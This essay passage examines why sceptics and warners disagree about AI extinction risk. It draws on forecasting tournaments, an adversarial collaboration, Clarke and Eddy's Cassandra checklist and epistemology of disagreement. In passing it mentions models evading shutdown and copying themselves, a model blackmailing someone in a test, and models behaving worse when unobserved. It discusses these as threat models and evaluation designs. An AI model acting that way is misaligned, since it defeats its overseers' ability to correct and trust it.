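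Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other in four months. They find this puzzling if the participants were revising their estimates by Bayes's rule. It is less puzzling, they suggest, if people were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, on questions too distant to embarrass them. (The organisers could hardly pay anyone in 2022 for being right about 2100.)

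They offer two pieces of evidence for this, both about the warners. People who strongly believed in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated the long-run AI risk that other participants would forecast. The extreme forecasts prove little, because someone who expects dangerous AI in 2050 should give alarming figures for 2100 and ordinary ones for 2024. The overestimate is better evidence of bias, because it was a mistake about other people's opinions, which anyone can check without knowing whether AI is dangerous.

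Critics replied that the doubters hadn't examined the arguments closely enough. Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered them before, perhaps including the AI experts, who may have worked in areas such as robotics. He thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, might not be enough even for a smart person. Another participant noticed that fewer people posted comments as the tournament went on. These objections were fair, but someone warning of a catastrophe could keep making them without ever saying how much study would be enough.

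### Eighty hours with the other side

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to answer the critics with a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They chose eleven sceptics from the tournament who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained themselves well. Nine of the eleven were superforecasters. They also recruited eleven concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned participants.

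The forecasters debated whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. They could question experts on AI risk, including one from Google DeepMind. Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other camp, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant, who had less to read.

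| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range after | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Raised their forecast | 5 | 0 |
| Lowered their forecast | 4 | 6 |

*One more sceptic raised a forecast only to correct a typing mistake.*

The concerned group's median forecast was 250 times the sceptical group's at the start and 167 times at the end. Little of this convergence came from the arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments or the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4.

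Lack of exposure is therefore a poor explanation for these eleven sceptics' doubts. Yampolskiy had written that a sharp mind could hardly study the best literature and remain unconvinced, but several of them did. He could reply that they hadn't read the best of it, or that 80 hours is too short. He would then need to say which reading and how many hours would be enough.

A person can also sit through 80 hours of argument without understanding it, so Rosenberg and colleagues asked all the participants for the best arguments on both sides. Each group described the other's position much as that group described it. One sceptic, whom the researchers call Blake, wrote a summary in the voice of an exasperated warner, complaining of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

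In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned side's arguments omitted the first one on that side's own list, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. The sceptics' own list began with nearly the reverse, that humanity will die out only if many things go wrong.

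These starting points can explain a large difference in the forecasts. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that extinction requires five independent things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance. The risk is then about 3%. If survival instead requires five independent things to go right, each with a 90% chance, the risk is about 41%. A sceptic who, even after 80 hours, had not noticed that the other side was counting the steps to survival would have missed something important. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that someone may be able to summarise an argument without understanding it deeply, but they doubt that misunderstanding was the main cause of the disagreement.

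### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides closer together. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would think about the risk if the event happened.

The best question they found was whether an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as METR, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown when operating "in the wild". The median sceptic thought there was a 1% chance of this, and the median concerned participant 25%.

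Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with Blake, who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who put it at 22.9%. If METR finds these abilities, Yael's estimate will rise to 30.5% and Blake's to 0.22%, so they will disagree more. If METR does not find them, Yael's estimate will fall to 19.4% and Blake's will hardly change. The researchers expect METR's answer to close about 5% of the gap between them. Most of the convergence would come from years in which nothing alarming happened and the concerned side lowered its estimates.

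A low forecast can't be expected to move far. The average of a person's possible future estimates has to equal their present one, so someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%. The researchers also note that 2030 is far from 2100 and that there may be a better question nobody thought of.

Still, the sceptics said what would worry them. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if METR found those abilities, and to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. By Popper's standard, they deserve credit for committing themselves beforehand. A warner may reasonably wonder how anyone could watch AI kill large numbers of people twice and still be nearly 99% sure that civilisation would survive it. The sceptics reasoned that killing everybody is very difficult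 and that society would respond to early disasters, both of which are empirical claims that a warner can dispute.

The strict definition of catastrophe explains only part of the difference. When the researchers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median sceptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%.

On some questions, participants disagreed about which way the evidence would point. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would increase their estimate of the risk, eight said it would reduce it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming. Members of both camps disagreed among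 themselves, so one side's blindness can't explain the split.

The two groups also trusted different people. The concerned participants would cut their median estimate from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named safety researchers halved theirs. The same news would not change the median sceptic's estimate. The sceptics would be far more impressed if superforecasters became worried. Gus, one of the sceptics, explained that the safety researchers "seem to think very differently to me", and that since he didn't find them convincing now, a change in their views might not matter.

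Trusting people who reason as you do is often sensible, but it can keep a group in error because its members will wait for one another to change their minds first. Under the independence rule, people may discount a dissenter only for reasons that do not rest on the disputed question. A sceptic who ignored safety researchers only because they think AI is dangerous would break this rule. Gus at least had a different complaint, which was about how the researchers think.

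### A danger that comes later

The sceptics could conceive of a bad ending, which Anders thought faith in progress had left people unable to do. Their median estimate was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of the mental work that matters to the economy, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88%. Many also said their own risk forecasts were worryingly high. One called a 1% risk "a high risk", and another said a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying warranted the same policies as a 25% chance.

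The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
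| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

*Median forecasts. Medians need not add up to 100%.*

The answers show that the sceptics could imagine AI going badly wrong and thought it fairly likely to happen eventually. The two groups disagreed mainly about when. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045. The median sceptic said 2450, though three of the eleven sceptics said never. Nobody can forecast as far ahead as the year 3023, and many participants acknowledged this about their long-range forecasts.

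A warner might call this a subtler kind of blindness, in which people admit the danger but don't expect it until long after they are dead. The sceptics expected a delay because they thought that some important tasks would keep needing people, as driving has, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that companies would be slow to adopt new systems. One concerned participant, Quentin, called the last of these the sceptics' most interesting and helpful point.

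### Scoring the short-term forecasts

If sceptics expect the danger too late, they may also have expected AI to improve too slowly, and this can now be checked. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

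| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so than the experts. On the Olympiad question, the experts expected the first gold medal in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035.

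The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. By Bayes's rule, if the results were independent, together they would favour the experts' understanding of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But they are far from independent, since better language models probably helped with all four, and someone who underestimated those models would have been wrong each time. The true figure is probably much closer to the ratio for a single question. The results still favour the experts on how fast AI improves, which is a different question from whether it will kill anyone.

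This is the strongest evidence in any of these studies that the doubters had a blind spot. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the sceptics as somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and that assumption proved wrong for AI. If the sceptics came to expect everything to happen a century sooner, much of the 12% risk they had assigned to the years from 2100 to 2200 would move to before 2100, and their risk estimate for this century would more than double.

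The same assumption served forecasters well elsewhere. A rule that predicted no change did at least as well as the typical individual forecaster across the 38 questions. Experts who expect fast progress in their own field will look accurate when it happens, but both groups expected too much from green technology, and the experts' errors were larger. In 2024, for example, machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

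Across the 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The Institute also found that the more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about long-term risk, with all the correlations close to zero. Neither warners nor doubters can therefore claim that the best short-term forecasters share their view. But most of the questions weren't about AI, so the result doesn't show whether the people who were right about AI in particular were more worried. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

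### Familiarity and concern

The best evidence for the ignorance diagnosis comes from people who work on AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed AI experts and found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. The experts who knew these ideas least were also the least concerned about catastrophe. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Field also found two polarised camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

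Field thinks that experts' lack of familiarity with AI safety significantly influences how they judge the risk. That may be true, but the least familiar experts would also be the least concerned if familiarity had no influence, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. Suppose that 200 of a thousand AI researchers are worried from the start, and that half of them read up on AI safety, as do a tenth of the others. If nobody changes their mind, 100 of the 180 who have done the reading are worried (56%), compared with 100 of the 820 who haven't (12%).

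A researcher could separate the two explanations by giving the safety literature to a random half of the experts who don't know it and comparing the halves later. The 2023 collaboration is a rough substitute for that experiment. It gave sceptics the literature and a great deal of discussion, and the median sceptic's forecast moved by 0.02 percentage points.

But the researchers had chosen those sceptics because they still put the risk below 1% in the tournament, after months among people who disagreed. Anyone the arguments could easily persuade was therefore less likely to qualify. A machine learning engineer who has never come across the arguments may well be calm for that reason, and some such engineers might change their minds if they heard them. So someone warning of a catastrophe should find out whether a doubter already knows the arguments, which usually takes a few questions.

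### Doubters who expect rapid progress

Some prominent doubters know the arguments well. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which many warners see as the route to superintelligence. But they think how fast AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves.

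Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. People who expect superintelligence say it will soon cure nearly every disease, and others answer that new drugs would still need years of clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues accept that the trials are the bottleneck and want to ask how regulators could make them faster.

They group many AI executives with some of the industry's strongest critics, because both expect superintelligence to overcome such bottlenecks. They say this view often leaves out the organisations and rules that stand in the way. Like Johnson and Verdicchio's objection to "AI anxiety", this objection is mostly about what an argument omits, so readers can check it.

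Narayanan and Kapoor's case is stronger on the benefits of AI than on the danger that others warn about. Clinical trials slow down a drug company because the company obeys the regulator, but an AI that had escaped human control would have no reason to obey. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they dealt with this partly by rejecting the premise. They called superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and argued that people can and should remain in control of AI as a tool. People who warn of catastrophe will think this assumes what is in dispute, but the disagreement is about machines and institutions, and the two sides can have it without diagnosing each other.

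Kapoor and colleagues are also testing part of their view. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended work. In their first trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. They plan to repeat the trials regularly with better models. If the papers start to pass, the team should become more worried about AI that improves itself. Though they doubt superintelligence, they want society to become more resilient to AI's risks now.

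### Biases that can survive a debate

Two groups can understand each other, argue for months and still be biased. The sceptics may have kept their views because superforecasters built their reputation by expecting little change, and they did so on short-term questions. Rosenberg and colleagues mention one large forecasting project in which the average question stayed open for 214 days. Nobody knows how much of the skill shown on such questions carries over to forecasts that reach to 2100.

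The concerned participants may have had more at stake. A reader who commented on the Institute's summary argued that if AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster would lose little by deciding that the risk was 2 or 3%. The same reader granted that superforecasters could be biased too. This is only a suspicion about motives, like the one Yampolskiy raised about AI researchers with careers to protect. The tournament gave more solid evidence that strong believers in AI risk misjudged other people's forecasts, but they could overestimate how many people agreed with them and still be right about the risk.

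The Institute noticed possible differences in temperament. The sceptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails, so they may have been more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences. If personality affects estimates of AI risk, it affects both sides, and we still wouldn't know which personality leads to better estimates.

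Failing to agree is not in itself a sign of bias. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents on other subjects reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could usually run an experiment together, but the people arguing about 2100 could not.

Some of these suspicions can be tested. The concerned participants gave more weight to long theoretical arguments than the sceptics did, and another reader asked whether they do so on every subject or only on AI. If only on AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they are attached to. Otherwise, it is their general way of reasoning, which may be good or bad. The same test applies to the sceptics, who may distrust long arguments only when the conclusion is alarming. The Institute wants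 to study whether the difference persists in other debates and whether people who trust such arguments forecast more accurately. It could study both using questions unrelated to AI.

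## Tests that separate a cognitive limit from a reasonable doubt

Someone warning a single doubter can't recruit a panel of forecasters and wait for months. A quicker method would be to learn from past disasters which warnings deserved attention and why people dismissed them. Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy tried to do this in *Warnings* (2017). Both men had worked on security at the White House, and Clarke had warned about al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 2001. They noticed that before many disasters, an expert had predicted what would happen and the authorities had ignored the prediction. They call such experts Cassandras, after the Trojan princess who foresaw disasters but could not persuade anyone to believe her.

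### The Cassandra coefficient

Clarke and Eddy looked for features shared by several past cases, including Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, Hurricane Katrina, the rise of ISIS and Bernie Madoff's investment fraud. They turned these features into a checklist of 24 items in four groups, which they call the Cassandra coefficient. According to The Washington Times (2017), the user scores each group as high, medium, low or absent.

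| Group | What the user looks for |
|---|---|
| The warning | Nothing like it has happened before; most experts wrongly reject it; the harm is too large to take in; it sounds outlandish; the danger is hidden in plain sight; a response is available |
| The decision-makers | Nobody is clearly responsible; they have other plans; the matter is too complex for them; the remedy offends their ideology; they lack courage; they settle for half-measures; they fail to notice the unusual |
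| The warner | Is a proven technical expert; relies on data; thinks along unusual lines; questions accepted views; feels personally responsible; is very anxious; puts people off |
| The critics | They won't speak until they are certain; they have a personal or professional stake; they are not experts; they say that now is not the time |

One of the disasters behind the list is the meltdown at the Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, after a tsunami flooded it. The World's *Scientist Warned of Tsunami Disaster in Japan* (2012) describes how a researcher named Minoura had found a layer of ocean sediment two and a half miles inland in north-east Japan and dated it to a tsunami in the year 869. He found more layers deeper down, which meant that such waves came about every thousand years and that another was overdue. He published his findings in scientific journals over the next twenty years.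 Clarke and Eddy's Cassandra for Fukushima was another scientist, the director of Japan's earthquake research centre, who warned the nuclear authorities.

Nobody alive had seen a wave like the one in 869. Clarke calls the resulting disbelief "first occurrence syndrome", and in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings* he also applies it to New Orleans, which had never flooded as badly as it did after Katrina. Someone could have tested this diagnosis before the wave came. An official who had never heard of the sediment was ignorant. One who accepted the dates, but felt safe because he remembered no such wave, was reasoning badly. A third might have understood the warning, worked out that a plant running for forty years faced roughly a 4% chance of a thousand-year wave, or more if one was overdue, and judged that risk acceptable, though many people would call his judgement reckless.

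Some of the other items explain less than they seem to. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) points out that the tsunami also killed people in tsunami evacuation sites. The officials who chose those sites had no reactors to protect, so a stake in nuclear power can't explain their mistake. The reviewer also notes that somebody persuaded the managers of another nuclear site to protect it properly. He is disappointed that the book hardly explains the difference, except perhaps that the person who warned them was more confident or louder.

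### Yudkowsky as a possible Cassandra

The second half of *Warnings* applies the checklist to living people who warn of disasters, including Yudkowsky. Clarke and Eddy do not endorse his forecast and leave the reader to decide. In a GeekWire article, they ask whether he is a modern-day Cassandra but do not answer.

The article calls a "wait and see" approach to superintelligence a form of satisficing, its term for settling for half-measures. Waiting is sensible if the danger is remote and the evidence will improve in the meantime, but foolish if the danger may arrive before anyone can recognise it, as Yudkowsky believes. Anyone who uses the diagnosis to fault doubters for waiting has therefore already sided with Yudkowsky.

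The item about experts, which the book calls "erroneous consensus", has the same problem. You can count how many experts reject a warning, but you can't call their consensus erroneous without first deciding that the warner is right. The book's count also seems to be wrong. It claims that nearly every computer scientist and neuroscientist with relevant expertise expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, within seventy years. Bayesian Investor replies that fewer than half expected one.

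Clarke told his audience at MIT that a true Cassandra is a recognised expert who hands the data to other experts, asks them to prove it wrong, and finds that they can't. This test works well for Minoura, because another geologist could have dug in the same fields and found no sediment. It works less well for forecasts about superintelligence, because there has been no earlier case for experts to examine. If experts couldn't have refuted a forecast even if it were false, their failure to refute it is very weak evidence that it's true.

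### Running the checklist on false alarms

Eddy told the podcaster James Altucher that "everybody in our book who was right" was a proven technical expert. To know whether expertise helps identify who is right, we also need to know how many of the people who were wrong were technical experts.

Suppose that a hundred people issue warnings and ten of them are right. Nine of those ten are experts who rely on data. If sixty of the ninety mistaken warners also fit that description, then 69 people fit it and nine of them are right. That is 13%, only slightly higher than the 10% for all warners. If only nine of the mistaken warners fit, the figure is 50%. Clarke and Eddy's case studies can supply the share of correct warners who fit, nine out of ten, but not the number of mistaken warners who do.

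A reader who commented on Clarke's article in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* made a similar point. If he started a blog for every major city and predicted an economic slump in each, he would be right about a few, and people should still ignore him. Bayesian Investor, who chooses investments for a living, says that thousands of people as competent as the book's Cassandra on Citigroup are always warning that something is wrong with some company.

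The reviewer also tried the checklist on the Madoff case, which Clarke and Eddy had used to build it. The warner scored high, the decision-makers moderate, and the warning and the critics low, so the reviewer would have given warnings about Madoff a fairly low priority. Clarke and Eddy might well have scored the items differently, but if two careful users disagree about a fraud that has already been exposed, they are unlikely to agree about AI. The reviewer then began scoring several other warnings, including a joke warning about the dangers of "dihydrogen monoxide" (water), and answered "maybe" for each.

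The sociologist Allan Mazur used a better method. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes his study of 31 public alarms about technology and health between 1948 and 1971. Enough time had passed for him to judge that 18 were valid and 13 were not, and he looked for early differences between the two groups. The amount of hype made no difference, but alarms were more often valid when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government agent or a campaign group. They were also valid more often when they arrived on their own than when the news was already full of other health scares.

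Mazur's clues don't give a clear answer on AI. Some of the warnings come from published research and some from campaigners, and they come amid many other worries about the same technology. The clues also rest on only thirty-one cases, and *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's warning about pesticides, would look like a false alarm by both of them.

Such a comparison is unlikely to be clear-cut, because a warning that people heed can later look like a false alarm. Bayesian Investor lists the Y2K computer crisis among the failed warnings, but programmers had repaired a great deal of software before 2000.

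Mazur compared the warnings. Testing a diagnosis of the doubters would require the same comparison for the people who dismissed them. In the 1970s, some people rejected predictions that population growth would soon cause more and more famines. If they also said that now was not the time, had careers at stake and found the remedy ideologically offensive, then those items are signs that someone disagrees with a warning, whether or not the danger is real.

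### The independence rule

"Erroneous consensus" breaks the independence rule, which the philosophers Adam Elga and David Christensen defend. Under this rule, when you decide how seriously to take someone who disagrees with you, you should set aside the reasoning that led you to your own view.

In Christensen's example, you and a friend who is equally good at arithmetic both work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill in your heads. You get $43 and she gets $45. You can't dismiss her answer by assuming that yours is right, because she could dismiss yours the same way. But if she has drunk a bottle of wine and you have drunk water, you have a reason to trust her answer less, whatever the correct share is.

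The rule also covers reasons for trusting people. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* gives two obvious reasons to take Yudkowsky's estimates seriously: he has probably thought about the subject more than anyone else, and he developed many of the early arguments. A doubter can accept both, but "He sees how hard the problem is" would not qualify, because the doubter thinks the problem is easier.

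The main objection is that strong evidence may itself justify thinking the other person is mistaken. The philosopher Thomas Kelly has argued that if you did the sum correctly, your working supports $43 better than your friend's faulty working supports $45. A climate scientist would object similarly. She has a century of measurements, and it seems perverse to ask her to ignore them when judging someone who says the planet isn't warming.

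Elga saw a related difficulty in disputes such as the one over abortion. The two sides usually disagree about many connected questions too, and if they set all of those aside, they may have nothing left by which to judge each other's reliability. The dispute over AI is partly like this, since the two camps also disagree about how fast society changes and how far to trust a long theoretical argument.

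Christensen has a partial answer. Suppose your friend says that each diner owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. You can reject her answer at once because you both know that a share can't be larger than the total. Evidence that both sides accept can therefore justify the kind of dismissal Kelly defends. The climate scientist has a good deal of such evidence. People who argue about superintelligence have much less, and a doubter who is sure that AI is safe can use Kelly's argument as easily as a warner who is sure that it isn't. The argument is therefore useless to anyone who hasn't yet decided.

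Breaking the rule can also make people overconfident. A warner's estimate already reflects the evidence about AI. If the warner uses that estimate to dismiss the doubters, and then grows more confident because no credible doubters remain, they have counted the same evidence twice.

### Defensiveness that other people can see

To apply the rule, a warner needs signs of bias that don't depend on who is right. Gillespie (2020), in *Disruption, self-presentation and defensive tactics at the threshold of learning*, looks for them in what people say and do rather than in unconscious defence mechanisms. He compares the way people protect their beliefs to an immune system with three layers. People first avoid a disruptive idea, then attack its legitimacy, and then limit its impact.

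In an argument about AI, a doubter might change the subject whenever it comes up, call the people who raise it cultists, or admit that a model blackmailed someone in a test but call it a glitch. Two observers can usually agree about whether somebody changed the subject, whereas nobody could observe the hidden wishes to which Freud traced a patient's objections. *The complaint handler's bind*, which applies the idea to organisations' replies to complaints, draws the same contrast. The older theory spoke of repressing a private thought, but researchers can look for people who avoid talking about something.

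Recognising a tactic doesn't show that it is unjustified, because some incidents really are glitches and some groups really are cults. *The climate battles of ideas* sorted readers' comments in the Portuguese press by the technique they used to neutralise the issue of climate change. Of 99 comments, 51 attacked the people raising the alarm and 21 denied human responsibility. Another 14 said that climate change was not happening, which the researchers also counted as a technique. Ample separate evidence shows that those 14 comments were false. But a similar study of AI, with a category for "it won't happen", would classify everyone who doubts an AI catastrophe as defensive.

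The layers are more useful if the observer counts only behaviour that would be poor whichever side was right, such as answering an argument nobody made or describing a report after refusing to read it. Even then, the signs may become less reliable over time. Gillespie thinks people adopt subtler defensive tactics when an audience learns to call them out. For example, a doubter who knows that insults look defensive can stop insulting people without listening any better.

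### The same study with the conclusion reversed

In *Morally offensive scientific findings activate cognitive chicanery*, Clark, Kerry and colleagues (2025) tested for bias without having to decide who was right. In five experiments with 7,040 American adults, they gave people short descriptions of research that were identical except for the conclusion. In one, half the participants read that liberals were more intolerant than conservatives, and the other half read the reverse. Because the methods and sample were the same, complaints about them should have been equally common in both groups.

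In the last and most varied experiment, both liberals and conservatives found more fault when their own side came out badly. They were more likely to say that the writing was incomprehensible, that no data could answer such a question, that the sample was too small and that the authors were bigots. Across fourteen measures, most on seven-point scales, reversing which side came out badly shifted liberals' answers by an average of 0.46 points and conservatives' by 1.09. In the fourth experiment, reading the unwelcome version also lowered people's trust in science in general.

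As a group, people who read the unwelcome version agreed more with contradictory complaints, which Clark and colleagues call "overkill". They agreed more that the researchers were unintelligent, and also that they were using their high intelligence to manipulate people. They also agreed more both that the finding was preposterous and that it was old news. Each participant judged a given finding against only one complaint from each pair, so the study doesn't show that any one person would make both complaints about the same finding.

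The first two studies were weaker. In the second, reversing the conclusion had little or no effect on how confusing people found the writing. People may also have used whatever complaint they were offered to rate the study poorly.

Kelly's objection applies here too, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge a version of it. If a study reports something wildly implausible, it can be reasonable to suspect that the researchers were incompetent or the sample too small. They therefore included complaints that no prior belief could justify. Someone with good reason to think liberals are tolerant may doubt a finding to the contrary, but swapping "liberals" and "conservatives" doesn't make the sentences harder to read.

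The same design would work for AI. A researcher could describe a single test of whether models behave worse when they think nobody is watching, then tell half the readers that the models did and half that they didn't. If doubters find only the alarming version unclear, they are dismissing it for the wrong reasons, and the same is true of warners who find only the reassuring version unclear. The result would describe groups, so a half-point shift in the average couldn't show that any one doubter is biased.

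### A doubter at 0.1% and a warner at 50%

Suppose Ruth puts the chance of AI killing everyone by 2100 at 0.1%, and Martin puts it at 50%. Each suspects the other of a blind spot. A friend with no opinion on the matter offers to ask both the same questions. The friend follows Yudkowsky's advice to look for factual errors before psychological ones, and so begins by asking how they arrived at their numbers.

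| | Ruth | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligence by 2100 | 20% | 90% |
| If so, it escapes human control | 10% | 70% |
| If so, it kills everyone by 2100 | 5% | 80% |
| All three | 0.1% | 50% |

Answers like these would suggest that Ruth and Martin read the evidence differently. Martin's total is 500 times Ruth's because their estimates differ by a factor of 4.5 on the first line, 7 on the second and 16 on the third, and these factors multiply. If Ruth adopted Martin's figure for the third line alone, her total would rise to 1.6%. She may think that some people on remote islands would survive even a hostile superintelligence. Martin can argue with her about that without discussing her imagination.

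If either of them can't break the number down, it may still be a sound hunch, but the friend has more reason to keep asking questions. The friend can then ask each of them to give the other's best argument in words the other would accept. Ruth might say that people would simply switch a dangerous AI off, and be surprised to hear that it could copy itself elsewhere or behave well until it was too late to stop. If her estimate then rises to 3%, she had been ignorant of the argument. She may instead already know it and be able to say why it doesn't persuade her. Martin has to pass the same test. He may never have heard that weaker systems could reveal their faults while people can still correct them, or he may know the argument only from a parody.

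Scope neglect can affect a person's concern about a risk without affecting her estimate of it, so testing for it takes two questions about concern. With eight billion people alive, even Ruth's 0.1% means eight million expected deaths. The friend can ask her what governments should spend to remove a 0.1% risk of a disaster that kills eight million people, and a week later ask about one that kills eight billion. If Ruth names about the same sum both times, she is neglecting scale, and Martin can fairly object to her calm, but the test gives him no reason to object to her 0.1% estimate.

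To check the estimate itself, the friend can ask how likely AI is to kill at least a million people, at least a billion, and everyone. If Ruth says 0.1% each time, she probably just means "no". Martin might reasonably give similar answers to all three if he thinks an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone. The friend can test him better by asking how likely extinction is by 2035, by 2060 and by 2100. If he says 50% for every date, he may be expressing how worried he is, or that he has no idea.

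Motivated dismissal is the hardest to detect in one person, because reading one version of a study influences how that person judges the other. The friend can instead describe an experiment before anyone has run it, and ask Ruth and Martin whether the method is sound and what each possible result would mean. Suppose both approve of a plan to compare how models behave when they suspect a test and when they don't. If the models behave much worse when they don't suspect a test, and Ruth now finds the method confused, she is probably protecting her view. If the models behave equally well in both cases, and Martin now says they must have suspected a test throughout, he is probably doing the same. His objection would be more credible if he had raised it at the start.

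The friend should also ask beforehand how strong the evidence would be. If both agree that the bad result is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, then by Bayes's rule Ruth should move from 0.1% to about 1%, and Martin from 50% to about 91%. Martin will think Ruth has barely moved, though she has responded to the evidence as much as he has. If she stays at 0.1%, she is ignoring evidence she agreed beforehand was strong. Likewise, if a good result is ten times as likely when AI is safe as when it isn't, Martin should drop from 50% to about 9% when he sees one.
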